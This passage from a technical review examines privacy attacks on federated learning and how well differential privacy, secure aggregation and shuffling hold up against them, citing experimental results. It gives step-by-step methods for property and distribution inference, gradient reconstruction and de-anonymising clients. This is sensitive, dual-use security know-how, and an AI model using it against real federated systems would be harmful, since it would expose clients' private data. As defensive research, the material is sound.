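For the property attack, Naseri and colleagues used a method that Melis, Song and colleagues introduced in 2019. It looks for properties that can be unrelated to the model's task. For example, if a client's photographs help train a model to recognise gender, the attack might find out whether the people in them wear glasses.

1. The attacker collects some records and labels them by whether they have the property.
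2. In each round, the attacker uses the current shared model to compute gradients for batches with the property and for batches without it.
3. The attacker trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of gradient apart.
4. The attacker applies the classifier to the updates from other clients.

The attack can also detect when a property appears or disappears during training, such as when a particular person first shows up in the photographs. In an active version, the attacker trains a local model to do the main task and also recognise the property. This tends to make the shared model represent records with and without the property differently, so the attacker can tell them apart more easily.

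Melis and colleagues argued that local noise would not stop the attack because it leaves the properties of the records unchanged. Naseri and colleagues expected DP-SGD to have some effect because it alters the training itself. They tested DP-SGD on more than 13,000 photographs of faces. The clients trained a gender classifier for 300 rounds, and one client, the attacker, tried to infer race. Only the attacker and the target had photographs with the property being inferred.

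The table shows the attack's AUC, the probability that the attacker scores a random example with the property higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1. The client noise had a record-level privacy budget of 10.7, and the server noise had a client-level budget of 8.1.

| Clients | AUC: no noise | AUC: client noise | AUC: server noise | Model accuracy: no noise | Model accuracy: client noise | Model accuracy: server noise |
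|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 90% | 83% | 85% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 89% | 81% | 83% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 88% | 80% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 87% | 78% | 79% |
| 25 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 85% | 70% | 77% |
| 30 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 81% | 68% | 73% |

The client noise lowered the AUC by at most 0.02, while the model lost between 7 and 15 points of accuracy.

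Adding clients protected the target much better than adding noise. With 25 or 30 clients, the attack was close to guessing even without a defence, so those rows are little help in judging whether noise works. The attack probably weakened because a fellow client sees only the average of everyone's updates, and the target's share of that average shrinks as clients join. Each client also had fewer photographs, because the total stayed the same. A server that receives every update separately would not face this dilution, so the results for 25 and 30 clients don't show that the target is safe from the server.

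The server noise failed too, although it covers a client's whole contribution. At a budget of 8.1, the limit on an attacker's advantage is 0.9994, which is practically no limit. At a budget of 4.7, the model never learned the task, with accuracy between 51% and 59% compared with 50% for random guessing. Naseri and colleagues could not find a budget that both stopped the attack and left a useful model.

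The two sets of tests are not perfectly comparable, because the membership and property attacks used different data and slightly different budgets, and nobody tried the membership attack on the face images. The budget of 10.7 is also so large that it formally guarantees very little privacy even for one photograph. These results therefore don't show whether property inference would still work under a much stricter record-level budget.

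### Trying a stricter budget

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, tested privacy budgets of 1.0 and 0.12 on a model that predicted income from US census records. Their experiment was not federated, and the attacker could only query the finished model. The attacker tried to infer the share of women in the training data, which in each comparison was either 50% or one of ten alternatives from 0% to 100%.

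The attacker first trains 50 shadow models on data with a 50% share of women and another 50 on data with the alternative share. The attacker then gives the same records to all the models and checks which group's predictions are more like the target's. To measure the difference between a shadow model N and the target model M, the attack uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their predicted probabilities, averaged over the records:

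$$D(N\,\|\,M)=\operatorname{E}_x\left[\sum_c N(x)_c\log\frac{N(x)_c}{M(x)_c}\right]$$

where N(x)_c is the probability that model N gives to class c for record x. Each pair of shadow models, one from each group, votes for the share whose model is closer to the target. The attacker chooses the share with more support.

DP-SGD lowered the attack's average accuracy from 82.5% against models trained without noise to 69.3% at a privacy budget of 1.0 and 73.4% at the much stricter budget of 0.12. But the attacker had trained the shadow models without noise, so the drop may have occurred only because they were a poor match for the target. Suri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shadow models trained using DP-SGD at the target's budget.

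| Target model's budget | Target model's accuracy | Attack with noise-free shadow models | Attack with matching shadow models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No noise | 77.9% | 82.5% | (same test) |
| 1.0 | 77.0% | 69.3% | 86.4% |
| 0.12 | 75.6% | 73.4% | 91.5% |

With matching shadow models, the attack was more accurate against the noisy models than against those trained without noise, and it was most accurate at the strictest privacy budget. An attacker could realistically know the budget because organisations often publish it. In federated learning, the server may also supply the training program that adds the noise.

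It is less clear why the noise would make the attack more accurate. The noise may have made the models simpler, and therefore easier to imitate. In another experiment, Suri and colleagues found that simple models such as linear regression and random forests leaked more than neural networks. The attack was right 87.1% of the time against the simpler models and 72.6% of the time against the neural networks.

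Even a privacy budget as small as 0.12 cannot guarantee that the share of records with a given attribute stays hidden in a large dataset. With the δ that Suri and colleagues used, the group privacy guarantee becomes trivial once two datasets differ by about 100 records. Changing the share of women in a dataset of 10,000 records from 50% to 20% changes 3,000 records.

### Counting leaked records

Accuracy alone can be misleading, because some pairs of shares are easier to tell apart than others. Suri and colleagues therefore also report n_leaked, which is Suri and Evans's conversion of accuracy into an equivalent number of records drawn from the training distribution. If the attack distinguishes a share a from a larger share b with accuracy ω, then

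$$n_{\text{leaked}}=\frac{\log\left(4\omega(1-\omega)\right)}{\log\rho}$$

where ρ measures how similar the two shares are:

$$\rho=\max\left(\frac{a}{b},\;\frac{1-b}{1-a}\right)$$

The value is zero for an attacker who is right half the time, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. When the shares are similar, ρ is close to 1 and the denominator is small, so the same accuracy counts as more leaked records.

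For the census models, average n_leaked was 4.2 without noise, 2.9 at a budget of 1.0 with matching shadow models, and 4.8 at a budget of 0.12. At the budget of 1.0, the attack was more accurate on average than without noise but leaked fewer records.

This can happen because n_leaked rises much faster near perfect accuracy. If the attacker has to distinguish a 50% share from a 20% share, improving from 60% to 80% accuracy adds less than one record to n_leaked, but improving from 90% to 99% adds almost five. If one attacker has 99% accuracy in one such comparison and 61% in another, while a second attacker has 85% in both, the second has a higher average accuracy (85% against 80%) but a lower average n_leaked (1.4 against 3.5).

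The attack on the noise-free models was probably nearly perfect in some of the ten comparisons and poor in others, because its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. The noise may have made the results more even. At a budget of 1.0, it is unclear whether the noise reduced the leak, because the answer depends on the measure. At 0.12, both measures are higher than without noise.

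Even the highest of these averages is equivalent to seeing about five records, which is enough to distinguish very different shares but not similar ones. A federated server may learn much more, because it sees many updates from one client instead of only the predictions of a finished model.

### Does noise work only by making the model learn less?

Suri and colleagues suggest that when noise does reduce distribution inference, it does so mostly by preventing the model from learning the distribution well. Across their tests of several defences, models that performed better at their task also tended to have a higher n_leaked, with a correlation above 0.55.

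In the DP-SGD test, the original attacker failed mainly because the shadow models were a poor match for the target models. Changing only the shadow models restored the attack completely, so the noisy target models had evidently learned enough to reveal the share of women. Poor learning therefore cannot explain most of the initial drop. The models with a privacy budget of 0.12 also leaked more than those with a budget of 1.0, even though they were less accurate.

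Adversarial training, which trains a model to handle slightly altered inputs, also had mixed results. On photographs of celebrities, the mildest version lowered the model's accuracy from 91.6% to 90.4%, and a stronger version lowered it to 88.5%. The accuracy of the attack on the share of women rose from 85.3% to 86.8% with the mildest version and to 88.3% with the stronger one. Only the strongest version reduced the attack's accuracy, to 58.9%, but it also reduced the model's accuracy to 75.7%.

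The leak also does not seem to depend simply on performance, because in most cases the model leaked a lot after a single pass through the data, before it had become good at its task. Training for much longer than necessary reduced the leak, but the model then began to overfit, which makes membership inference easier.

The explanation seems right for very heavy noise but not for moderate noise. An attacker can infer almost nothing from a model that has learned almost nothing. In Zhou and colleagues' test on handwritten digits, the attack failed only once the noise had made the model itself fail. A moderately noisy model can still be useful while letting an attacker who knows about the noise infer the aggregate. Suri and colleagues got better protection by resampling the training data to change the aggregate itself, but this requires knowing in advance which property to hide.

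### Attackers who know about the noise

Matching the defence also helps attackers who see gradients instead of a finished model. Li, Koike-Akino and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients In Machine Learning*, tested five defences against attackers who knew about the defence and attackers who did not. In the main test, a model predicted income from census records that omitted gender, and the attacker tried to infer the gender shared by all 16 people in a batch. The attacker trained a classifier on gradients computed from 1,000 other records.

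Without a defence, an attacker who combined evidence from several rounds reached an AUC of 0.99. Larger batches made the attack more accurate, because averaging over more records obscures their individual differences and makes their shared properties easier to detect.

Li and colleagues measure an attacker's advantage on a linear scale from 0, for accuracy no better than the best blind guess, to 1, for perfect accuracy. One defence kept only the largest 1% of each gradient's entries. It stopped an attacker who did not know about it, but one who knew about it still had an advantage of 0.78, compared with 0.94 without a defence. Another defence changed each gradient just enough to fool a classifier like the attacker's. The changes depended on gender, so an attacker who trained on altered gradients became perfectly accurate.

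DP-SGD was the only defence that reduced the informed attacker's advantage almost to zero, but its success depended on how the attacker compressed the gradients, which have too many entries for a simple classifier. The original attacker used max-pooling, which splits the gradient into groups of neighbouring entries and keeps the largest entry in each. Noise easily changes which entry is largest. Li and colleagues then tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which gradients vary most. They kept 50 directions and discarded the rest, along with the noise in them.

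| Budget per step | Compression | AUC | Correct guesses |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 96.9 | Max-pooling | 0.30 | 57% |
| 96.9 | PCA | 0.98 | 94% |
| 6.46 | PCA | 0.70 | 70% |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right about 68% of the time. At a privacy budget of 96.9, the noise was therefore enough to stop the attack that used max-pooling, but it did little against the one that used PCA. With 15 times as much noise, the PCA attack did barely better than always guessing the more common gender, although its AUC of 0.70 means the gradients still contained some information about gender. Li and colleagues found that stopping the attacks completely often took so much noise that the model performed worse.

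This test shows that record-level noise can hide a shared property in a small batch. Larger batches would probably need more noise, since they helped the attacker when there was no defence.

Li and colleagues explain that noise protects gender because it limits how much information the noisy gradient contains about the original gradient, and the noisy gradient cannot contain more information about gender than that. Enough noise therefore protects every property, even though the record-level guarantee does not cover properties. But a gradient can have tens of thousands of entries, so it can contain a lot of information even when each entry is very noisy, and the attacker in this test needed only one bit.

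### How well does the noise protect records?

Reconstructing a record is harder than estimating an aggregate because the attacker needs many accurate numbers instead of one. In *Differential Privacy* (2025), Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues tested an attack that tries to recover an image from its gradient, g. The attacker starts with a random image x and label y, computes the gradient they would produce, and adjusts them to make that gradient more like the real one:

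$$(x^*,y^*)=\underset{x,\,y}{\arg\min}\;\lVert\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x,y)-g\rVert^2$$

The researchers tested DP-SGD with privacy budgets of 8, 25 and 50, and found that it greatly reduced the quality of the reconstructions. The test was fairly easy for the attacker, because the images were small handwritten digits and the model's starting weights were chosen to make reconstruction stable. However, this type of attack often fails even without noise if it starts from a bad guess, so a more reliable method might recover more.

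A variant called PDP-SGD did not stop the attack, although the model remained accurate. It adds a penalty to the training loss instead of adding random noise to the gradients:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{PDP}}=\mathcal L+\kappa\sum_i\theta_i^2x_i^2$$

where θᵢ is a model weight, xᵢ is the corresponding input and κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is not random, so an attacker who knows the formula can presumably include it when trying to match the gradient.

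Dishonest servers can sometimes defeat local noise even when they are looking for one record. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretically Unmasking Inference Attacks Against LDP-Protected Clients in Federated Vision Models*, studied clients that add noise to their images' numerical features before training. The server inserts two layers into the model that measure how far each record x is from a target record T. The output of these layers is

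$$z=\max\{\tau-\lVert x-T\rVert_1,\,0\}$$

where τ is a small threshold. If a client's record is close enough to the target, z is positive and one of the model's biases has a non-zero gradient. Otherwise, the gradient is exactly zero. The attack fails only if the noise pushes the target record beyond the threshold or brings a different record within it.

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack was almost 100% accurate at privacy budgets of about 5 to 6. With one method of adding noise, lowering the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 80% reduced the model's accuracy by at least 20%. A budget of about 1.4 would guarantee that no attacker is right more than 80% of the time.

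Nguyen and colleagues also attacked vision transformers, which divide an image into patches. The success rate approached 100% at budgets of 3 and above. A budget of 3 for the whole image would limit an attacker to about 95%, but clients in this test added noise to the numerical representation of each patch, so the budget may cover only a patch.

These results are consistent with the membership tests by Naseri and colleagues, in which noise with a budget of 8.6 reduced a dishonest server's accuracy on CIFAR100 to 53%, because the formal guarantee allows nearly perfect attacks in both cases. Where the noise is added also matters. Nguyen and colleagues' clients added noise only to the data, so once a noisy record triggered the server's detector, nothing hid the resulting gradient. DP-SGD would clip that gradient and add noise to it. Still, DP-SGD's success against one membership attack is not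 evidence that a budget of 8.6 protects records from every attack.

### More recent tests and claims

Wei and colleagues are among the researchers who still present local noise as a defence against property inference. The noise in their system limits what one sample can change, so it could plausibly hide a pattern that appears in only a few records. They argue that it makes property inference much less effective by hiding "fine-grained patterns" in the data, but a property that hundreds of samples share is not fine-grained.

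The closest recent test gives mixed results. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) compares differential privacy with VEIL, its own method of disguising data before training. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, property inference achieved statistically significant success in two against differential privacy and in one against VEIL. That difference is too small to favour either method. The paper also notes that a non-significant result does not prove a property is hidden, since an attacker with more data or better background knowledge might succeed.

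*IntraShuffler* (2026) describes an attack on federated clients that choose their own privacy budgets. The clients add noise locally and a shuffler removes their identities, but the server can see each update's budget. The server uses the known noise mechanism to create pairs of clean and noisy gradients, then trains a model on them to remove noise at any given budget. Differences between the clients' data leave patterns in the cleaned updates, from which the server can still infer private information. Varying budgets help the server because it can adjust the cleaning to each update, but it could train a similar model if every client used the same budget.

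## Does protecting or hiding the whole client close the gap?

Record-level noise leaves a client's label distribution exposed because it is only large enough to hide one record. Client-level differential privacy adds enough noise to hide a client's entire contribution, including its label distribution. A model trained across thousands of clients remains useful despite this noise, but with ten clients the noise usually makes it too inaccurate to use.

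### Noise on the scale of a client

In the usual version, each client shortens its whole update Δᵢ to a length of at most C, just as it would if it were adding the noise itself. But here the server adds the noise, once, to the sum of the updates from the m clients in the round, and then divides by m:

$$\tilde\Delta=\frac1m\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i\min\!\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\right)+\mathcal N(0,z^2C^2I)\right)$$

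where z is the noise multiplier. Removing a client changes the sum by at most C, however many records it has and whatever their labels are.

In the earlier DP-SGD example, a client's majority class produced an entry of −0.12 in the bias gradient, about 31 times the standard deviation of the noise. If C and z are both 1, client-level noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the sum, so the size of the same entry is only 0.12 times the standard deviation.

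When the server adds the noise, client-level differential privacy protects clients from anyone who sees the resulting model. The server itself still receives the clipped updates, unless another method hides them. Clients that distrust the server can each add noise to their whole update, but the average then contains much more noise.

### Thousands of phones or ten hospitals

The noise in the average update has a standard deviation of zC/m in each direction, so doubling the number of clients halves it. Google's keyboard app, Gboard, has enough clients to benefit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, used 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7, which gives noise of about 0.001C in each direction. With ten hospitals, the same multiplier would give 0.7C.

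The length of the noise vector also depends on the number of parameters. Xu and colleagues' smallest model has 2.4 million parameters, so the noise vector is about 1.7 times as long as the longest possible average update. Training can still work at that ratio because much of the noise cancels over thousands of rounds. With ten hospitals, the ratio would be about 1,100.

Xu and colleagues compared training on 500 phones with a noise multiplier of 0.54 to training on 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7. The ratio of phones to noise was almost the same, and the final models were about equally good on more than three language tasks. The extra phones allowed 13 times as much noise per client. Ten hospitals would need a multiplier of about 0.01 to get the same ratio, and that would protect practically nothing.

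Small federations can do better by training fewer parameters. *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning* (2025) considers noise at the level of each institution, or silo, and finds that the ratio of signal to noise in the combined update behaves like

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{a\,n}{d}}$$

where n is the number of silos, d the number of trainable parameters, σ the noise multiplier and a a measure of how well the silos' updates agree. With 96 silos and about 500,000 parameters, a network trained from scratch did no better than chance at any noise level that gave a meaningful guarantee. Starting from a pretrained network and training only a small final part cut the number of parameters roughly ten-thousandfold, which improves the ratio about a hundredfold. The resulting models kept 85% of their noise-free accuracy on images and 81% on text. This helps only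 if a suitable pretrained network exists, and ten hospitals would still have much less room for noise than 96.

### What a budget of 8 allows

A privacy budget of 8 allows an outcome to become almost 3,000 times as likely when a client's data change. That bound alone would not prevent an attacker from being right 99.97% of the time about whether a client took part.

The definition of neighbouring datasets can weaken the guarantee further. In Gboard's definition, two datasets are neighbours if setting all of one device's contributions to zero turns one dataset into the other (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024, *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*). Changing a hospital's pneumonia share from 30% to 40% would therefore take two steps, removing the old dataset and adding the new one. This would double a privacy budget of 8 to 16 for an attacker trying to tell the two shares apart.

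Gaussian noise does protect clients better than these figures suggest. Google often reports its strength as ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). For a single release with Gaussian noise, ρ is half the square of the sensitivity divided by the noise's standard deviation, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an attacker facing two equally likely possibilities can be right at most

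$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\rho/2}\right)\quad\text{or}\quad\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2\rho}\right)$$

of the time. The first limit is for deciding whether a client took part, and the second for deciding which of two datasets it used.

At Google's δ of 10⁻¹⁰, a budget of 8 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.72, which makes the limits 73% and 88%. The noise therefore keeps a worst-case attacker uncertain, but it gives fairly little protection to a client that wants to hide which of two label distributions it has. If the client also contributed to a second model with the same budget, the 88% limit would rise to more than 95%.

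### Google's keyboard models

According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google first deployed a keyboard model with a formal differential privacy guarantee in February 2022. The model predicted the next word for people typing in Spanish and had a ρ of 0.81. By 2023, Xu and colleagues had trained more than twenty such models, and Google required differential privacy for every new one. McMahan and colleagues report privacy budgets from 4.84 to 11.58 for later models.

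Google has since rebuilt the system. In September 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data* reported a live test of an English model with a ρ of 0.215, about a third of the production model's 0.641. Each arm of the test included 3.5 million devices, and people typed about as fast and corrected as many words as before.

The table compares these two models with the 2023 models that re-rank suggestions as people type, showing only those with the smallest and largest ε. The budgets for the two English models are converted from ρ at the same δ. The last two columns apply the limits above.

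| Model | ρ | ε | Limit for guessing whether a phone took part | Limit for guessing which of two datasets it used |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Russian, 2023 | 0.32 | 5.13 | 66% | 79% |
| Portuguese (Portugal), 2023 | 0.99 | 9.56 | 76% | 92% |
| English, previous production model | 0.641 | about 7.5 | 71% | 87% |
| English, new system | 0.215 | about 4.1 | 63% | 74% |

These limits are for an attacker who knows everything except the one fact in question. A real attacker who sees only the finished keyboard model would probably do far worse.

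The new system achieved its smaller budget mostly by controlling how often each phone takes part. In the old system, phones joined when they were charging and on Wi-Fi, and one phone could take part in up to 8 of the first 5,000 rounds. The new system collects all the data first, then spreads the phones evenly over the rounds, so no phone takes part more than three times. To reach a ρ of 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, compared with 9.54 for the old one.

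It also changes who has to be trusted. In Xu and colleagues' system, the server added the noise, so the guarantee did not limit what the server could learn from the updates. In the new system, phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Sealed-off processors decrypt the data, train the model and add the noise, and Google's operators see only the noisy results. Outsiders can check the published code to see how much noise it adds. The guarantee also holds against the operator as long as the processors really are sealed, but according to the paper, current hardware has known security limitations.

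Each privacy budget covers one model. A German phone could contribute to both the next-word model (ρ = 0.48) and the re-ranking model (ρ = 0.89) that Xu and colleagues describe. Values of ρ add up, so the total would be 1.37, which corresponds to an ε of about 11.5. The published figures also don't count the modest amount of experimentation used to choose training settings.

The protected unit is a device. Someone who types on both a phone and a tablet has two units, and the guarantee for that person is weaker than the published number.

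### Facts that many clients share

Client-level noise leaves federation-wide statistics readable because it averages out over many clients, just as record-level noise averages out over a client's many records. Suppose each of 6,500 clients sends the share of its records that have a certain label, and the server adds noise with a multiplier of 7 to the sum. The error in the average share is then 7/6,500, or about 0.1 percentage points. With ten clients, the error would be 70 percentage points, which would hide the federation-wide share as well as each client's.

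A keyboard model is supposed to learn some population-level statistics, such as which words are common, and whether these should be protected is a separate question.

Smaller groups of clients lose protection too. The ρ for a group of k clients is k² times the ρ for one client. Fifty phones belonging to one company would have a combined ρ of about 540 even in Google's new system, so the guarantee places no practical limit on what the model might reveal about a project name that all fifty employees type. The name might still be hard to find among the contributions of millions of other phones, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that.

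### One person at several hospitals

Protecting each client does not fully protect a person whose records are spread over several clients. If a patient has visited 16 hospitals in a federation, removing the patient changes 16 clients' datasets. Under group privacy, a client-level privacy budget of 4 becomes 64 for that patient. Some systems avoid this problem by assuming that each person contributes data to only one client. One example is *DP-Hype* (2025), a method for choosing training settings privately.

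Subject-level privacy instead makes the person the protected unit, wherever their records are. *Subject Membership Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suri, Kanani and colleagues, 2022) tested how much this choice matters. It used images of letters and digits handwritten by 3,500 people and spread the images from half of these people over 16 clients, with about 140 images per person. The attacker tried to find out whether a given person was in the federation, using samples of their handwriting that were not in the training data.

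This makes the attack a kind of distribution inference. The attacker checks whether the model has an unusually low loss on the person's handwriting style, which is a property of many records, by counting the samples with a loss below a threshold. The threshold can be set using as few as five people whose membership is already known.

The table shows the results with a budget of 4. Random guessing would be right half the time.

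| What the noise protects | Attack accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 82% | 91.9% |
| One record | 73% | 85.1% |
| One person | 65% | 81.5% |
| One client | 51% | 41.0% |

The attack kept much of its effectiveness when noise was scaled to protect one record, as expected when each person has 140 records. Noise scaled to protect one client stopped the attack, but each of the 16 clients added its own noise, and the model lost more than half its accuracy. A model that has learned so little about handwriting can reveal little about who wrote it. Noise scaled to protect one person was the best compromise, although the attack still did better than guessing. Cutting the privacy budget per person to 0.5 weakened the attack further but reduced the model's accuracy to 57.4%.

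The risk also depends on how much people's data differ. Suri, Kanani and colleagues repeated the attack on a model that predicts the next letter in Shakespeare's plays, treating each character as a person. The characters all use the alphabet in much the same way, and the attack did no better than guessing, even without noise.

### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation avoids the loss of accuracy because it adds no lasting noise. The clients in a round agree on large random numbers, called masks, that add up to zero. Each client adds its mask to its update before sending it, and the masks cancel when the server computes the sum. Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 9 and 2 and use the masks 40, −25 and −15. The server receives 45, −16 and −13, which add up to 16, the same as the sum of the true values. Real systems mask every entry of the update, using arithmetic that wraps around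 at a fixed number so that a masked value reveals nothing about the original.

Summing the clients' updates before the server sees them stops attacks that need a particular client's update, as long as the server sees only one sum. But federated training produces a new sum in every round, usually from a different set of clients. If clients A and B have a sum of 5, B and C a sum of 7, and A and C a sum of 6, the server can work out that A, B and C have values of 2, 3 and 4.

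*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) turned this into an attack. Real updates change from round to round, so the equations never fit exactly, and solving them for every entry of a large update works poorly. The server therefore solves for a single number per client, chosen to reflect the target property.

1. In each round, the server uses its own data to compute updates with and without the property.
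2. It trains a simple classifier, logistic regression, to tell them apart. The classifier begins by reducing an update to one number, a weighted sum of its entries.
3. The server applies the same weights to the aggregate it received. Because the weighting is linear, the result is the sum of the participating clients' numbers.
4. After many rounds, it estimates each client's average number by regression, giving more weight to rounds in which the classifier worked well.
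5. It looks for the assignment of the property to clients that best explains all the sums.

The regression in step 4 rests on the equation

$$G_r=\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_{r,i}\,x_i+\text{error}_r$$

where G_r is the number computed from round r's aggregate, xᵢ is client i's average number, and A_{r,i} is 1 if client i took part in the round and 0 otherwise. The server has to know who took part, which it normally does because it selects the clients. It does not break the protocol, so the clients cannot detect the attack.

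In the main tests, 10 of 50 clients took part in each of 300 rounds. Five clients had a particular image in their training data, and the server tried to identify those clients. Kerkouche and colleagues measured success by the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged clients that had the image with the share of clients with the image that the server flagged. A perfect score is 1, and flagging every client would give 0.18. On handwritten digits, the attack reached 0.86 when each client had 20 images. The same method could also identify clients that were sabotaging the training, and its lowest score in any scenario was 0.69.

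The attack typically needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients. It was less accurate when clients had more images, since each image then had less effect on the update. It also weakened when there were more clients, though less than simpler methods did. For example, a method that reconstructs whole updates scored 1 at finding saboteurs among 50 clients, but only 0.21 among 200.

Kerkouche and colleagues did not try to estimate label distributions, and their clients received images at random, so the clients' label shares would have been similar. But a label's bias entry is already a single number that adds up across clients, as the method requires. A client's label share also affects the whole update, so its effect would not shrink as the dataset grows, unlike the effect of one image. The label distribution may therefore be an easier target than the one they tested, at least early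 in training.

This attack mainly threatens small federations in which the same clients take part repeatedly. Each client in the experiment took part in about 60 rounds. Xu and colleagues combined secure aggregation with client-level noise for two of their keyboard models. In the American English model, no phone took part in more than two of the 1,360 rounds. With about 15 million phones and only 1,360 sums, the server would have far too few equations to solve for each phone.

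Client-level noise can also protect a client in a small federation from this attack, because the privacy budget limits what all the rounds together reveal. But the noise must be added before the server sees the sum. In Xu and colleagues' version, the server received the exact sum and then added the noise, so the formal guarantee did not apply to the server.

### Shuffling the updates

A shuffler instead passes on every update but removes the senders' names and mixes up the order. The contents of an update can still identify its sender when clients' data differ, because their updates then look different.

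The June 2026 study *IntraShuffler* measured how much survives. Its attack uses each client's declared privacy budget to remove noise from updates. The study simulated 200 clients, with 20 taking part in each of 50 rounds, on three energy datasets and one photograph dataset. Each client added noise with a privacy budget of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8 per round.

The denoising model raised the average similarity between a noisy update and the true one from 0.12 to 0.45, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The server then used a second, "surrogate" model, which it had trained on data from a similar source, to sort clients into groups based on their cleaned updates, such as households that use most of their electricity by day or by night. It also matched the most similar cleaned updates from different rounds to follow a client over time. Denoising raised the accuracy of this matching from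 18% to 76%.

The proposed defence, also called IntraShuffler, puts clients with similar budgets into buckets and shuffles each parameter separately. One client's first parameter might end up next to another client's second, so the server never receives any client's complete update. The shuffling doesn't change the sum for each bucket, and the models were as accurate as with ordinary shuffling. The table shows how often the surrogate model identified a client's group correctly.

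| Client's budget per round | Noise only | Noise and ordinary shuffling | Noise and IntraShuffler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 1 | 41% | 38% | 32% |
| Above 1, up to 4 | 63% | 55% | 34% |
| Above 4 | 81% | 72% | 36% |
| Overall result | 78% | 69% | 33% |

The paper describes the results in the last column as near random and does not give the number of groups behind them. That description would fit three groups, but guessing between day and night households would be right half the time.

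It is also unclear whether the noise protects a whole client or a single record. The paper's formula adds noise to a client's whole update, and an appendix refers to client-level guarantees. But the paper also says it sets the noise by "a standard DP-SGD mechanism", which would normally protect one record. The measured similarity of 0.12 fits record-level noise better, because noise that protected the whole client at a privacy budget of 8 would leave a similarity of only about 0.02 for an update with 10,000 parameters. The attack is therefore weak evidence about client-level privacy. Even if the noise did protect whole clients, a budget of 8 per round would add up to about 40, because each client took part in about five rounds.

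In one of the smaller tests, on the photographs, when every client had a similar mix of classes, the server matched updates across rounds about 5% of the time, no better than chance. When the mixes differed, it was right 42% of the time with noise alone, 31% with ordinary shuffling, and 12% with IntraShuffler. The differences in label distribution seem to have made clients' updates recognizable.

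Shuffling each parameter separately hides which values came from the same client, but the server still sees every value. If one client in a bucket has an unusually large bias entry for pneumonia, the server can see that entry, although it cannot easily tell which client sent it. Secure aggregation within each bucket would give the server the same sum without revealing the individual values.

The defence also depends on the shuffler not colluding with the server. The shuffler receives each client's noisy update intact, and if it shared these updates with the server, only the noise each client added would protect that client. Small buckets are another weakness. With 20 clients per round and five possible budgets, a bucket would have only about four clients unless the shuffler merged it with a neighbour. Merging hides each client in a larger group, but it mixes very noisy updates with cleaner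 ones, so the server can no longer give the cleaner ones as much weight.

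## Is revealing an aggregate a breach of privacy?

Researchers designed differential privacy to let people learn aggregates. If a server infers a hospital's share of pneumonia cases from a noisy update, the noise is still working as designed, and many specialists would say that nobody's privacy has been breached. Others call the same result an attack. Much of the disagreement is about whether the privacy in question is the patients' or the hospital's.

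*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) explains the intention of differential privacy with a story about a smoker named Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer. The finding harms Mary by raising her insurance premiums, but they would have risen whether or not her data were in the study. It also helps her, because she now joins a programme to quit smoking. Differential privacy guarantees that taking part will make almost no difference to what happens to Mary, but the study's conclusions may still be unwelcome to her.

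A stronger promise would rule out most research. The statistician Tore Dalenius had earlier counted it as a disclosure if statistics let someone guess more confidently about a person. By that standard, any informative study of smokers discloses something about Mary to anyone who knows she smokes, because it lets them make a better guess about her health. Near and colleagues explain in the 2023 draft of their guidelines for NIST that statistics generally cannot meet Dalenius's standard and still produce scientific knowledge. They prefer a standard under which a database should reveal nothing about a person that others could not learn without that person's data.

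The same argument came up in a dispute over the Census Bureau's plan to add differentially private noise to 2020 US census data. Kenny and colleagues had used 2010 census data with this kind of noise added to predict the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions were as accurate as those from the ordinary 2010 data, which they took as a sign that the noise might not protect everyone's privacy.

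Ten researchers, including Dwork, replied that the method should allow accurate predictions. In *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, 2021), they point out that the prediction depends only on how common a surname is in each ethnic group and who lives in the neighbourhood. The prediction can change if a voter moves across the country, even though the voter's ethnicity stays the same. They argue that calling such predictions a breach would "define science to be a privacy attack".

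Their reply is convincing about the voters, but the method also relies on the ethnic makeup of individual census blocks, which the bureau publishes deliberately. A federated client may never have agreed to publish the equivalent facts about itself.

### Predicting labels that the noise protects

Research on label differential privacy, which protects only the label of each record and treats the rest as public, shows how much an observer can learn without breaking the guarantee. It suits online advertising, where an ad's description is public but whether a particular user clicked on it is private.

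Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, tested a simple attack in which the attacker runs the finished model on the public part of each training record and takes its prediction as the secret label. With a privacy budget of only 0.1, one model classified 97.0% of new handwritten digits correctly, and the attack recovered 96.2% of the training labels. For a model trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.6% and 86.9%.

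Both models used a prior, an advance estimate of which labels were likely for each image. Without one, models with the same privacy budget classified only 14% to 24% of new images correctly, and the attack did about as poorly. The attack succeeds when the model is accurate, regardless of the budget.

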